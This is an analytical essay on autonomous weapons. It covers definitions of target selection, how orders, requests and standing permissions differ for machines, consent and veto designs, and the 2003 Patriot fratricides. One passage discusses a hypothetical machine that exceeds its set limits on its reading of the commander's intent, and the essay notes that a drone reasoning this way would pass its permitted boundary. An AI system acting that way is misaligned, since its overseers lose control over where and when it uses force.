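# Autonomous weapons and human orders: when a machine may choose and attack a target on its own

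## What does it mean for a weapon to act without a human order?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A person activates the weapon by putting it into a state in which it can search for targets and attack them. Armed forces have deployed such weapons since about 1980, mainly guns and missiles that shoot down incoming fire faster than a person could. Since 2014, governments have discussed whether to restrict them at meetings in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Better sensors and artificial intelligence will probably allow these weapons to attack more kinds of targets in a wider range of places.

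A gunner sees a tank through her sight, judges that it belongs to the enemy, and fires at it. In a second case, her unit instead launches a drone over a valley, with instructions to attack any tank of a certain model that it detects there in the next two hours. A person has given an order in both cases, but only the gunner's order concerns a particular tank that someone has looked at. The unit gave the drone only a description, so at launch nobody in the unit knows which tank the drone will strike, where that tank will be, or whether the drone will find one.

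### The steps of an attack

Military doctrine divides an attack into steps. For targets that turn up at short notice, NATO forces use the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. This means that a person or machine has to find an object, identify it, track it, decide to attack it, fire, and assess the result. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari compares this sequence with the work that machines now do.

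Machines already carry out many of the steps in finding and attacking a target. Project Maven, a United States military programme, uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in video and satellite images. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed and more than twenty other states have adopted, can search for a target, fire at it and check whether it was destroyed without operator input. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Its crew launches it into a chosen area, where it searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without human confirmation.

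| Step | What happens in the tank example | Machines that already do it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor picks up an object in the valley | Maven, Phalanx, Harpy |
| Identify | The object turns out to be a tank of the right model | Maven, for many objects; Harpy, for radars |
| Track | The sensor follows the tank as it moves | Maven, Phalanx |
| Decide | Someone or something settles on this tank as the one to attack | Phalanx, for incoming missiles; Harpy, for radars. This is the disputed step |
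| Fire | The weapon strikes | Phalanx, Harpy |
| Assess | Someone or something checks the damage | Phalanx |

The disputed step consists of several smaller ones. In a planned NATO operation, as Sari describes it, political leaders first decide which kinds of target may be considered. Analysts then develop candidates, reviewers check that each is lawful to attack, and staff put the remaining candidates on a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list and rank them. The crew that attacks must still positively identify the target. An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of this process. With Harpy, people choose the category (hostile radars) and the area, and the machine finds a specific radar.

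There is no authoritative answer on whether "selecting a target" means choosing the category of target, finding a particular instance, or both. Sari points out that each reading has a drawback. If selection includes choosing the category, even Harpy does not select its targets entirely by itself, because people chose the category. If selection means only finding the instance, the machine does all of it, but the term leaves out everything people decided beforehand. Sari thinks it is unrealistic for now to expect a deployed weapon to run the whole process, from discovery to legal review, partly because it would need on-board computing close to that of a headquarters intelligence cell.

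### Where the Pentagon draws the line

The definitions that most discussions start from stand in the glossary of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive also sends some autonomous weapons to senior officials for approval, but its definitions have had a life well beyond the Pentagon. There are five that matter here:

- An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, after its activation, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator".
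- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still needs no approval to begin one.
- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one that its makers or users intend to attack only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.
- *Target selection* is the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement".
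- A *specific target group* is a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, flight of aircraft or flotilla of ships. A general class of target does not count, and neither does a type, such as a particular model of tank.

So an officer selects the target when she tells a missile battery to attack "that formation of tanks", but not when she says "any tank of that model". The glossary doesn't explain why it draws the line there, but the valley example provides a reason. A formation is a set of vehicles that already exists when the officer picks it. She has some evidence about those vehicles and their surroundings, so even if the missile hits the third tank in the column when she expected it to hit the first, it has hit something she judged. A model of tank is a description that also fits tanks nobody in the unit has looked at, perhaps one standing next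 to a clinic or one that her own side captured last week. She made no judgment about either of those tanks when she chose the model, and which vehicle gets hit depends on which object the machine matches to the description.

A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that the operator decides which targets to attack. The Department even puts some missiles that find their target only after launch in this category. Crews firing these missiles must use tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in the sensor's view when it switches on. If a crew fires the same missile into a wide area where it may lock on to any vehicle of a type, then on Sari's analysis it starts to become a weapon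 that selects its own targets. The category therefore depends on how the missile is used, and an inspector could not determine it from the missile alone.

Much of the public debate uses different terms, based on a person's place in a "loop". With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves the attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. With humans *out* of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and nobody can intervene in time.

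*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, treats the difference between having a human "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as one of degree. It classes a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving within a zone as out of the loop, even though the commander who turned it on can also turn it off. It does so because the gun selects and engages targets by itself and because a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The entry's terms can confuse readers who also consult Pentagon texts. It calls weapons with a human on the loop "semi-autonomous", while the Pentagon classes them as autonomous because an operator who can stop an attack has not thereby chosen its target. The Pentagon's scheme is clearer because it separates the question of who picked the target from whether anyone could have called off the attack.

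### How much one order can cover

Strictly speaking, no existing weapon acts without a human order, because somebody activates it. Activation works as an order in the ordinary military sense, an instruction from someone in authority that the recipient must carry out. *Warfare* describes the change as a shift from a physical gesture, such as pulling a trigger, to turning on a device with a built-in ability to select and engage targets. An autonomous weapon does not receive a second order that picks out the target. The practical question is how large an area, how long a period and what kinds of target the first order can cover before it stops being a decision about the attacks that follow.

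Once activated, an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings fit a "target profile", such as the shape, heat, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. This uncertainty grows with the length of time and the size of the area in which the weapon operates. If a ship's crew switches on a defensive gun when missiles are already on the way, little can change before it fires. But if a weapon is active across a whole valley for two hours, a column of refugees may take the road that the tanks were using.

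The kind of target also matters, because some objects are military only some of the time. A missile, a tank or a military radar is a military object by its nature, but a civilian bus becomes one only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC warns in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that such a bus may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time of the strike. A target profile can capture the shape of a bus far more easily than its current use.

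Military orders have mostly limited autonomous weapons to narrow uses. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships. It says most operate only where there are no civilians, many are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and the ICRC also sees a recent trend towards looser limits.

The Department of Defense requires its weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or obtain more input from the operator. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's group of government experts, lists time and area too, along with the types of target and the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake on its own. Neither document gives a figure in hours or square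 kilometres. In 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while the weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise their judgment before the weapon selects anything. His questions appear in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

### Software that recommends targets

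Much of the military AI in the news is decision-support software, not weapons. It proposes or ranks targets, and people then decide whether to attack. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn divide military action into three stages: deciding to start an operation, working out what to strike, and using particular weapons against particular targets. Decision-support software belongs to the second stage and autonomous weapons to the third. Israel's Habsora system, for example, reportedly checks whether a suspect telephone is at a given address and then alerts an analyst, but it cannot attack the address itself.

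The distinction is valid, but it is a poor guide to how much thought a person gave to an attack. Sari notes that some of these tools may leave the operator with little to do beyond confirming a decision. If software proposes a building as a target, an officer approves it after a glance, and a guided bomb destroys it, the bomb still counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions because an operator selected the target.

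### Rival definitions

States did not agree on a description of lethal autonomous weapons until 2026. On 4 September, the expert group adopted by consensus a report that characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with resulting loss of life and without intervention by a human operating the system. Horowitz and Kahn stress that this is a characterisation and not yet a definition.

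Sari calls the formula a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. That would have excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the parts operate together. Read literally, it could cover any sensor or analysis program that can supply information for an attack, which would make it hard to distinguish weapons from decision-support systems. The chair considered the new wording equivalent to the old.

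The group's drafts came close to the American position on the difference between choosing a particular tank formation and choosing only a model of tank to attack. Under the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025, a human setting the parameters of the target is not enough to exclude a weapon from the description. The June 2026 draft, which Sari quotes, excluded weapons whose users determine the specific target or group of targets. When a later version added the moment of engagement, one delegation objected, according to a United Nations transcript, that the essential question is who determines the target.

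Other definitions are wider or much narrower. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons because the victim's presence sets them off, with no human decision at that moment. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to mines, and Sari argues that a mine selects nothing because it only reacts and does not choose between possible targets. The narrower British doctrine of 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This definition let the government declare that it had no such weapons and did not intend to develop any. The United Kingdom has since softened that wording.

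In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the philosophers Lundgren and Wood object to demanding tests of this sort because such tests settle arguments in advance. They make the same objection to the 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which describes an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that altered itself in the field could never pass a legal review, so the definition amounts to a ban. This criticism seems too harsh, because Taddeo and Blanchard treat a weapon's ability to change its own rules as optional. Lundgren and Wood prefer the Pentagon's definition with two changes. They restrict it to machines, because a trained attack dog would otherwise qualify, and they add "if properly functioning" so that the rules still cover a broken weapon. Further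 terms can then narrow the definition for a given purpose.

Horowitz and Kahn would ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, rather than whether it is autonomous. This describes the hardware well, but anyone writing a rule or a contract still needs a threshold, and loose terms have already had consequences. They write that the public break in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic resulted partly from the difference between what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meant by "fully autonomous weapons" and what the Pentagon means by "autonomous weapon systems".

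## What is the difference between an order, a request and a standing permission?

When the unit in the valley launched its drone, the crew and the drone received different kinds of instruction. The crew had an order to launch, which they had to carry out whether or not they agreed with it. The drone had a set of conditions: a tank of a certain model, in this valley, within two hours. Those conditions resemble a standing permission, which is authority to fire whenever certain conditions are met, without a new order each time. Soldiers also make requests of one another, and a request gives the recipient a reason to act but leaves them free to decline. People usually move between the three without noticing, but a weapon's designer has to decide which kind each instruction is, because that determines what the weapon does when the instruction conflicts with the rest of its task.

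### What an order does

Legal philosophers worked out much of the theory while trying to explain how laws bind people. In *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, the Spanish translation of his 1982 essay, Hart (1997) argues that someone who gives a command shows that she wants something but does not report it as a fact. He says the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham was mistaken to treat a command as a statement about what the speaker wants. A man who hears that his house is on fire runs home because of the fire. If his officer tells him to go home, he should go because she told him to, and both of them understand that she meant her order to be his reason for going.

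Hart says an order gives a content-independent and peremptory reason to act. The reason is content-independent because it comes from the officer's authority, so a different order from her would have given the soldier just as good a reason. It is peremptory because the soldier should let the order replace his own deliberation about whether to act, rather than weigh it as one more consideration.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called a reason not to act on certain other reasons an "exclusionary reason". On his account, an order gives the recipient a reason to do something and also forbids him to disobey on certain grounds. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, illustrates this with a promise. A woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch when her neighbour invites her to a brunch that she would enjoy more. The brunch is still a good reason to skip lunch, and she may think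 about it as much as she likes, but she must not break her promise because of it.

Suppose an army driver has orders to take the long road to a depot, but he is tired and the short road looks clear. Both facts are still reasons to take the short road, and he can radio his opinion to his sergeant, but he may not turn off because of them.

An order excludes only some of the reasons its recipient would otherwise weigh. Heuer points out that an urgent call from an elderly relative can defeat the promise to have lunch, because the promise never excluded reasons of that sort. Likewise, the driver may turn back if he finds that a bridge on the long road has collapsed, and the law requires soldiers to refuse some orders. Anyone who writes an order for a machine therefore has to decide in advance which reasons it excludes.

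Some critics doubt that exclusion is distinctive. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry suggested that an authority may instead give people a reason to count some considerations for more, or less, than they otherwise would. The difference is hard to see from outside in a human soldier, because one who gives orders enormous weight will nearly always behave like one who refuses to weigh them at all. In software these are two different programs, and they behave differently when the machine calculates that a great deal depends on disobeying. That is also when the officer most needs to know what the machine will do.

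### What a request does

*Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (1985), John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken's formal study of what people do by speaking, classes both orders and requests as directives, which are attempts to get a hearer to do something. A request allows refusal, while an order does not and relies on the speaker's authority or power. Craig's *Raz and His Critics* (2009) opens with a passage in which Raz makes a similar comparison. People who give orders or make requests intend the hearer to treat their words as a reason for action, but only a valid command gives a peremptory reason, and only a person in authority can issue such a command.

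The wording of an instruction is a poor guide to whether it is an order or a request. Lewis (2018), in *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, describes a kindly bus mechanic who says "please" when she tells her apprentice to change the oil. An apprentice who took this as optional would have badly misunderstood her. So would a captain who thought she could refuse when her colonel said he would be grateful if she moved her guns. A weapon that classified instructions by their wording would make the same mistake, so it needs to identify who is speaking and what authority that person has over it.

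Lewis uses the word "request" only for an attempt to give someone a new reason to act without obliging them to. In his main example, a woman running for office wants a friend to manage her campaign. The friend already knows this, so she learns nothing when the candidate asks. But Lewis thinks that asking gives the friend a new reason to help, though she can still say no.

According to the philosopher David Enoch, as Lewis reports him, a speaker who gives an order or makes a request creates a reason by triggering a conditional one that already existed. It was already true that if the sergeant commands a march to the barracks, the soldier ought to march, and the sergeant's command meets that condition. A grocer who raises the price of milk also triggers a reason, in this case for her customers to shop elsewhere, but she doesn't intend them to respond because they recognise her intention. People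 who give orders or make requests do intend this, and for Enoch that separates orders and requests from all the other ways of changing what people have reason to do.

Lewis accepts most of this but thinks it fails to explain why the recipient of a request has a choice. He argues that a request works only if the recipient values the person making it in a way that nobody can demand, such as with affection or admiration. Weltman, in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, rejects the premise, shared by Lewis and Enoch, that requests create reasons. He argues that they reveal information that was already relevant, such as the fact that somebody needs help.

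Weltman's account is probably enough for machines. If an infantry platoon asks an armed drone for support, the drone can treat the message as evidence that the platoon is in trouble and weigh that evidence against its other tasks. The request can't appeal to the drone's affection for the platoon, because it has none.

### How artillery turns requests into orders

An artillery observer can see the target but usually has no authority to make the guns fire. Under the US Army's manuals on observed fire, his radio message, known as a call for fire, is a request. He identifies himself, gives the target's location and description, and proposes a way of attacking it. The message goes to a fire direction centre, a small team that calculates the settings for the guns.

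An officer in that centre decides whether to fire and how. She has to consider ammunition, other units that want fire at the same time, and where friendly troops are. Her team tells the observer what it is going to shoot, which may differ from what he asked for, and sends fire commands to the gun crews. The crews load the shell, set the fuze, point the gun and fire without reconsidering whether the target is worth firing at.

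The observer requests fire, and the officer at the centre turns the request into an order to the gun crew. This suits what each of them knows, because the observer sees the target and the officer sees the competing demands. The gun crew may see neither, so it would gain the least from reconsidering the decision. Opening fire requires authority, but anyone who sees a danger can call "check firing", and the crews must stop at once.

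An autonomous weapon could take over different jobs in this arrangement. A machine that replaced only the gun crew would act on an order for each target. One that replaced the fire direction centre would receive requests from several units and choose which to answer. In that case, nobody would have ordered the particular attack, even though a human had requested it.

### Permission to fire

A permission lifts a prohibition but doesn't require anyone to act. Raz's example, which Craig repeats, is a secretary who may open his employer's mail. The secretary has authority to do something others may not, but he commands nobody, and he breaks no rule if he leaves a letter sealed.

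Air-defence crews work under permissions because an aircraft or missile can arrive faster than an order. United States doctrine has three "weapons control statuses", which differ in how much they permit:

| Status | Aircraft identified as friendly | Unidentified aircraft | Aircraft identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May not fire | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | May not fire | May not fire | May fire |
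| Weapons hold | May not fire | May not fire without a formal order | May not fire without a formal order |

Crews may defend themselves under all three statuses. Commanders can set different statuses for different kinds of aircraft or parts of the sky, so a battery might be "tight" for aeroplanes and "free" for drones.

"Weapons free" and "weapons tight" differ only in the middle column. Under "weapons free", a crew may shoot at an aircraft unless they have evidence that it is friendly, while under "weapons tight" they may shoot only if they have evidence that it is hostile. A commander who changes the status decides who bears the risk when the crew can't identify an aircraft. Under "weapons hold", the narrowest status, the crew again needs an order to shoot, except in self-defence.

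None of the three weapons control statuses is an order to fire. A human crew under "weapons free" may still decide to wait if an unidentified aircraft is flying oddly. If an engineer turns "you may fire if these conditions are met" into software that fires whenever they are met, the permission becomes a conditional order, even though the conditions are worded the same. Anything missing from the list of conditions then has no effect on whether the software fires, though a human crew could have taken it into account.

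Designers can restore some of this discretion, for example by having the weapon refer unusual cases to an operator. They must then specify what counts as unusual, or train the software to recognise it.

### One instruction, three designs

Suppose the drone is already over the valley when an officer radios, "Do not attack the vehicle by the bridge." The drone's software scores each possible attack by its military value and normally carries out the highest-scoring one. It could handle her message in three ways.

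If the message is an order, the software treats it as a hard limit. It removes the vehicle from the list of possible targets before it calculates any scores, so no score can put the vehicle back.

If the message is a request, the software subtracts a penalty from the target's score. Suppose the penalty is 8. An ordinary tank by the bridge is worth 6, which leaves −2, so the drone doesn't attack it. A missile launcher worth 10 would leave +2, and the drone would attack it, working as designed. A designer can raise the penalty to 1,000, but the drone would still attack a target that scored more than that.

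As part of a standing permission, the message adds a condition. The drone may attack an object only if it is a tank of the right model, in the valley, within the two hours, and is not the vehicle by the bridge. If the software can't confirm all four conditions, the drone does not fire.

The designs also behave differently when the target's identity is uncertain. Suppose smoke drifts across the river, and when it clears, the software gives only a 50 per cent chance that the tank it sees is the one the officer meant. For the drone that treats her message as a request, the expected penalty drops from 8 to 4 while the tank is still worth 6, so it attacks. The drone with the hard limit needs a threshold for how probable it must be that an object is the protected vehicle. If that threshold is 90 per cent, the limit works like "weapons free" and no longer protects this tank. The drone with the permission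 cannot confirm the last condition, so it holds its fire, as it would if this vehicle were under "weapons tight".

Even these percentages may mislead. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. The number measures how well the image fits the software's model, and it can be badly wrong in fog or when the enemy has put out cardboard decoys. The reliability of a hard limit therefore depends on how well the machine can recognise what the limit protects.

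The officer also did not give a reason for her instruction, which is a problem for all three designs. If captured soldiers are inside the vehicle, the instruction should still apply to it after it drives away. If she wants to spare the bridge, the instruction should apply to the place and protect the next vehicle that stops there. A pilot could ask her, or guess from what he knows of the operation. The software can apply the instruction correctly only if somebody has already chosen whether to tag the vehicle or draw a circle around the bridge.

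A practical weapon would probably combine the designs. A permission would define what it may attack, hard limits would set the exceptions, and scores would be used to choose among the remaining targets. Mathematical models of obedience address the separate problem of whether a machine would have an incentive to get around its limits.

### Consent and veto

The process can also start with the machine, which finds a target for a person to respond to. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a scale with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does the whole job, and at level 10 the computer decides what to do and whether to tell anyone. Levels 5 and 6 have become important for weapons. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the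 human in time to stop it.

At level 5, the human operator is in the loop. The machine needs her consent to attack, so its message works as a request. At level 6, she is on the loop and has a veto. The machine already has permission, so its message is only a notice, and she has to give an order to prevent the attack.

The two arrangements can lead to the same attacks if the operator answers every message promptly, but they differ when nobody answers. Suppose a machine proposes 100 attacks in a night, and the operator fails to respond to 20 of them because the enemy is jamming the link or she is busy. Under consent, none of the 20 goes ahead, even if one of the targets is a missile about to hit her ship. Under a veto, all 20 go ahead, including any against a misidentified target.

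The choice between a veto and consent is mostly about whether the weapon should attack if the operator doesn't respond. A veto makes sense against a missile heading for a ship, because failing to stop it could kill the whole crew and there are few other things to hit on an empty sea. Consent makes more sense against a vehicle on a public road, because it may turn out to be a bus and the unit can often attack it later. If an enemy jams the link, a weapon that needs consent can't attack, but a weapon subject only to a veto keeps attacking and nobody can stop it.

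An operator also needs enough time to use a veto. Sheridan and Verplank wrote of "plenty of time". An operator who gets three seconds to read a message, check a picture and press a button formally has a veto but cannot use it in practice.

### Commanding a machine by intent

Consent and veto both depend on a working link and an attentive operator. Some researchers would rather have officers command machines as they command subordinates. Most Western armies say they practise "mission command", which has roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the limits on how to achieve it, which together are called the commander's intent. Her subordinates choose the means.

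Tactical Notebook, a newsletter that reprints older military texts, describes a regiment that must march through a defile, a narrow passage, as the enemy approaches. The colonel could order his advance guard to occupy some woods, but the situation may change within minutes and make the woods useless. He would do better to order the guard to protect the regiment as it passes through, and let the officer on the spot choose the position. In Raz's terms, this order excludes less than an order to occupy the woods would. The officer may not reconsider whether to protect the regiment, but he can weigh everything that bears on how to do it. The colonel remains fully responsible even though he no longer chooses the position. According to an NDU Press (2017) text on American military command, a superior who grants authority to subordinates "retains full responsibility" for the whole force.

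Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose extending this practice to machines. It would replace meaningful human control, the standard that a person must control the use of force in substance and not only in form. They object that control requires constant links, which an enemy can attack, and slows the decisions that autonomy was meant to speed up. They take six common principles of mission command and ask which ones a machine can satisfy. Robert Bunker, who assessed the same principles in 2020, thought that machines could accept risk, could not take part in mutual trust, and could only partly manage shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change his four partial answers to "yes", but by understanding they mean "functional confidence", and they keep initiative within bounds. They agree with him about trust, because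 a machine cannot trust its commander.

Hepworth and colleagues base the more generous verdict largely on a story they invented. A driverless vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but it has entered a dead zone and the message fails. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's purpose was to save the soldier, and the commander approves the decision when he learns of it. They present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

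The decision is sensible for an ambulance, but the same reasoning would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose the drone over the valley is following a tank that drives just past the edge of its permitted area, and the link goes down. By the ambulance's logic, the drone should carry on, because its purpose was to destroy tanks. It would then be treating the boundary as a request rather than an order, when nobody could object. The Pentagon's rule on time and area would require the drone to break off, since it could not reach its operator for more input. Hepworth and colleagues do want machines to operate within certified bounds, and they could specify some limits that a machine may never relax. Those would be ordinary hard limits, and the commander's intent would have no bearing on them.

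The most common objection to the proposal is that machines do not understand intent. A lieutenant who understands why she has an order can tell when following it to the letter would defeat its purpose. She can also spot a case that her colonel would have ruled out if he had thought of it. Hepworth and colleagues concede that machines lack human understanding, but reply that a commander can rely on a machine that has a working model of the mission, its limits and its purpose. This reply has some merit, because the colonel can't see into the lieutenant's mind either and judges her by her training and past behavior.

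But he has good evidence about her, and there is much less about machines. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that research on shared understanding has measured only how well people understand the machine, mostly with questionnaires, while the machine's own understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". They also describe how easily soldiers could misread a machine. In their example, a supply vehicle stays close to the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data, but the platoon concludes that it has grown attached to him. Current language models can restate an order fluently, which makes such misreading more tempting, but a good paraphrase is weak evidence of what a weapon will do in a case the order didn't mention.

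Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" to this debate, relies more on preparation than on the machine's grasp of purpose. Her model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" for a machine that will act when no human can intervene. The commander would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down events too fast for people to follow, such as a cyberattack, and speeding up months of undersea patrol. The directive would set out what the machine can do, where and in what conditions it may operate, which missions it may carry out, what risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the machine to keep records for later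 review.

This is, in effect, a carefully written standing permission. It addresses one worry about permissions, that the person who grants them has not thought about what they allow. But that person may still not foresee enough. Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. She suggests that machines may do better, since designers can restrict them to a few functions and a machine will not later reject the agreed terms.

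The restriction helps more than the machine's constancy. Patients' directives mostly fail because events differ from what the patients imagined, and constancy does not protect a machine's directive from the same problem. For a torpedo sent to disable a warship, one of Devitt's less controversial examples, the possible surprises may be few enough to list. There are many more for a drone over an inhabited valley, and a drone that follows its directive perfectly will keep searching for tanks after the road has filled with refugees.

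## What happened when air-defence systems were allowed to fire on their own?

Navies were among the first to give machines advance permission to fire, because an incoming missile could hit a ship before its crew had decided what to do. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying Soviet missiles. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, the sinking heightened fears that existing defences reacted too slowly. The US Navy accepted the Phalanx gun into service at the end of the 1970s.

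Published sources usually give Phalanx an effective range of about 1.5 kilometres. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so it crosses that distance in five seconds. A missile three times as fast takes less than two. A driver needs about a second and a half just to start braking for an unexpected hazard. A sailor would have to notice a new track on a display, judge whether it was a missile and press a button, and the gun would still need time to hit the missile.

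A radar on a ship's mast can detect a missile skimming the waves from roughly 25 kilometres away, which gives the crew a little over 80 seconds' warning. That is long enough for a person to switch the gun to automatic, but waiting for approval of each burst makes little sense once the missile is in range.

The number of incoming missiles matters as well as speed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, draws in *Patriot Wars* (2017) on more than 35 years of work on air defence, much of it for the US Army. He is wary of automatic fire, but accepts that many ballistic missiles arriving together could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot.

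### What the crew can do in each mode

Under defined conditions, the air-defence systems Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can all attack without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI. Phalanx protects one ship at very short range. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, links a powerful radar to missiles that reach much further. Patriot is the US Army's truck-mounted missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles.

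| System and mode | What starts an attack | What the crew can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | An operator approves it | Decline to fire |
| Phalanx, automatic | A track fits the preset limits | Stop the gun |
| Aegis, manual and semi-automatic | An operator approves it | Decline to fire |
| Aegis, automatic ("Auto-Special") | A track fits conditions that officers entered beforehand | Halt the attack, or turn a key that blocks all launches |
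| Patriot, semi-automatic | An operator approves it | Decline to fire, or abort the missile in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | The computer classifies a track as a threat and a launcher is ready | Halt the attack, put launchers on standby, or abort the missile in flight |

The crew must consent to an attack in the manual and semi-automatic modes, but can only veto one in the automatic modes. That veto is weak in Patriot, whose automatic mode Hawley describes as mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which an operator can influence what the computer does next. Patriot's engineers adapted the logic from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, but Patriot operates in a lower and much busier part of the sky.

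When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for them to manage each engagement by hand. Hawley says the Army was overconfident after the war. He warned in 1992 that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble, but his warning had no effect.

### The British Tornado

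On the night of 22 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the fullest official account, summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent a coded signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

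The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and because it did not answer identification signals. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

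Both ways of identifying the Tornado as friendly failed. Its encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use the simpler unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded them. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board was referring to this limited contact when it wrote that the battery was operating "autonomously".

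The British summary does not name the firing mode, but it says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person approved the shot. However, Hawley writes that commanders changed their procedures after the accident in a way that let batteries stay in automatic, so automatic operation may already have been normal. If someone did approve the shot, the approval added little protection. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot display shows the computer's conclusions as icons, and this crew had almost nothing to check the icon against.

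The board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules for firing, the training, the missing codes, the faulty transponder and the route the aircraft had to fly. It noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command placed more emphasis on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that Central Command's investigators found the crew had followed their rules and had not been negligent.

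### The US Navy F/A-18

Commanders now wanted a second check before each shot. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April, eleven days after the first accident, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An early-warning aircraft tracked them and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them, but did not match its tracks to that report and classified the jets as unknown, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Patriot then showed a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending.

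The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired, within seconds according to CNA, and the missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White.

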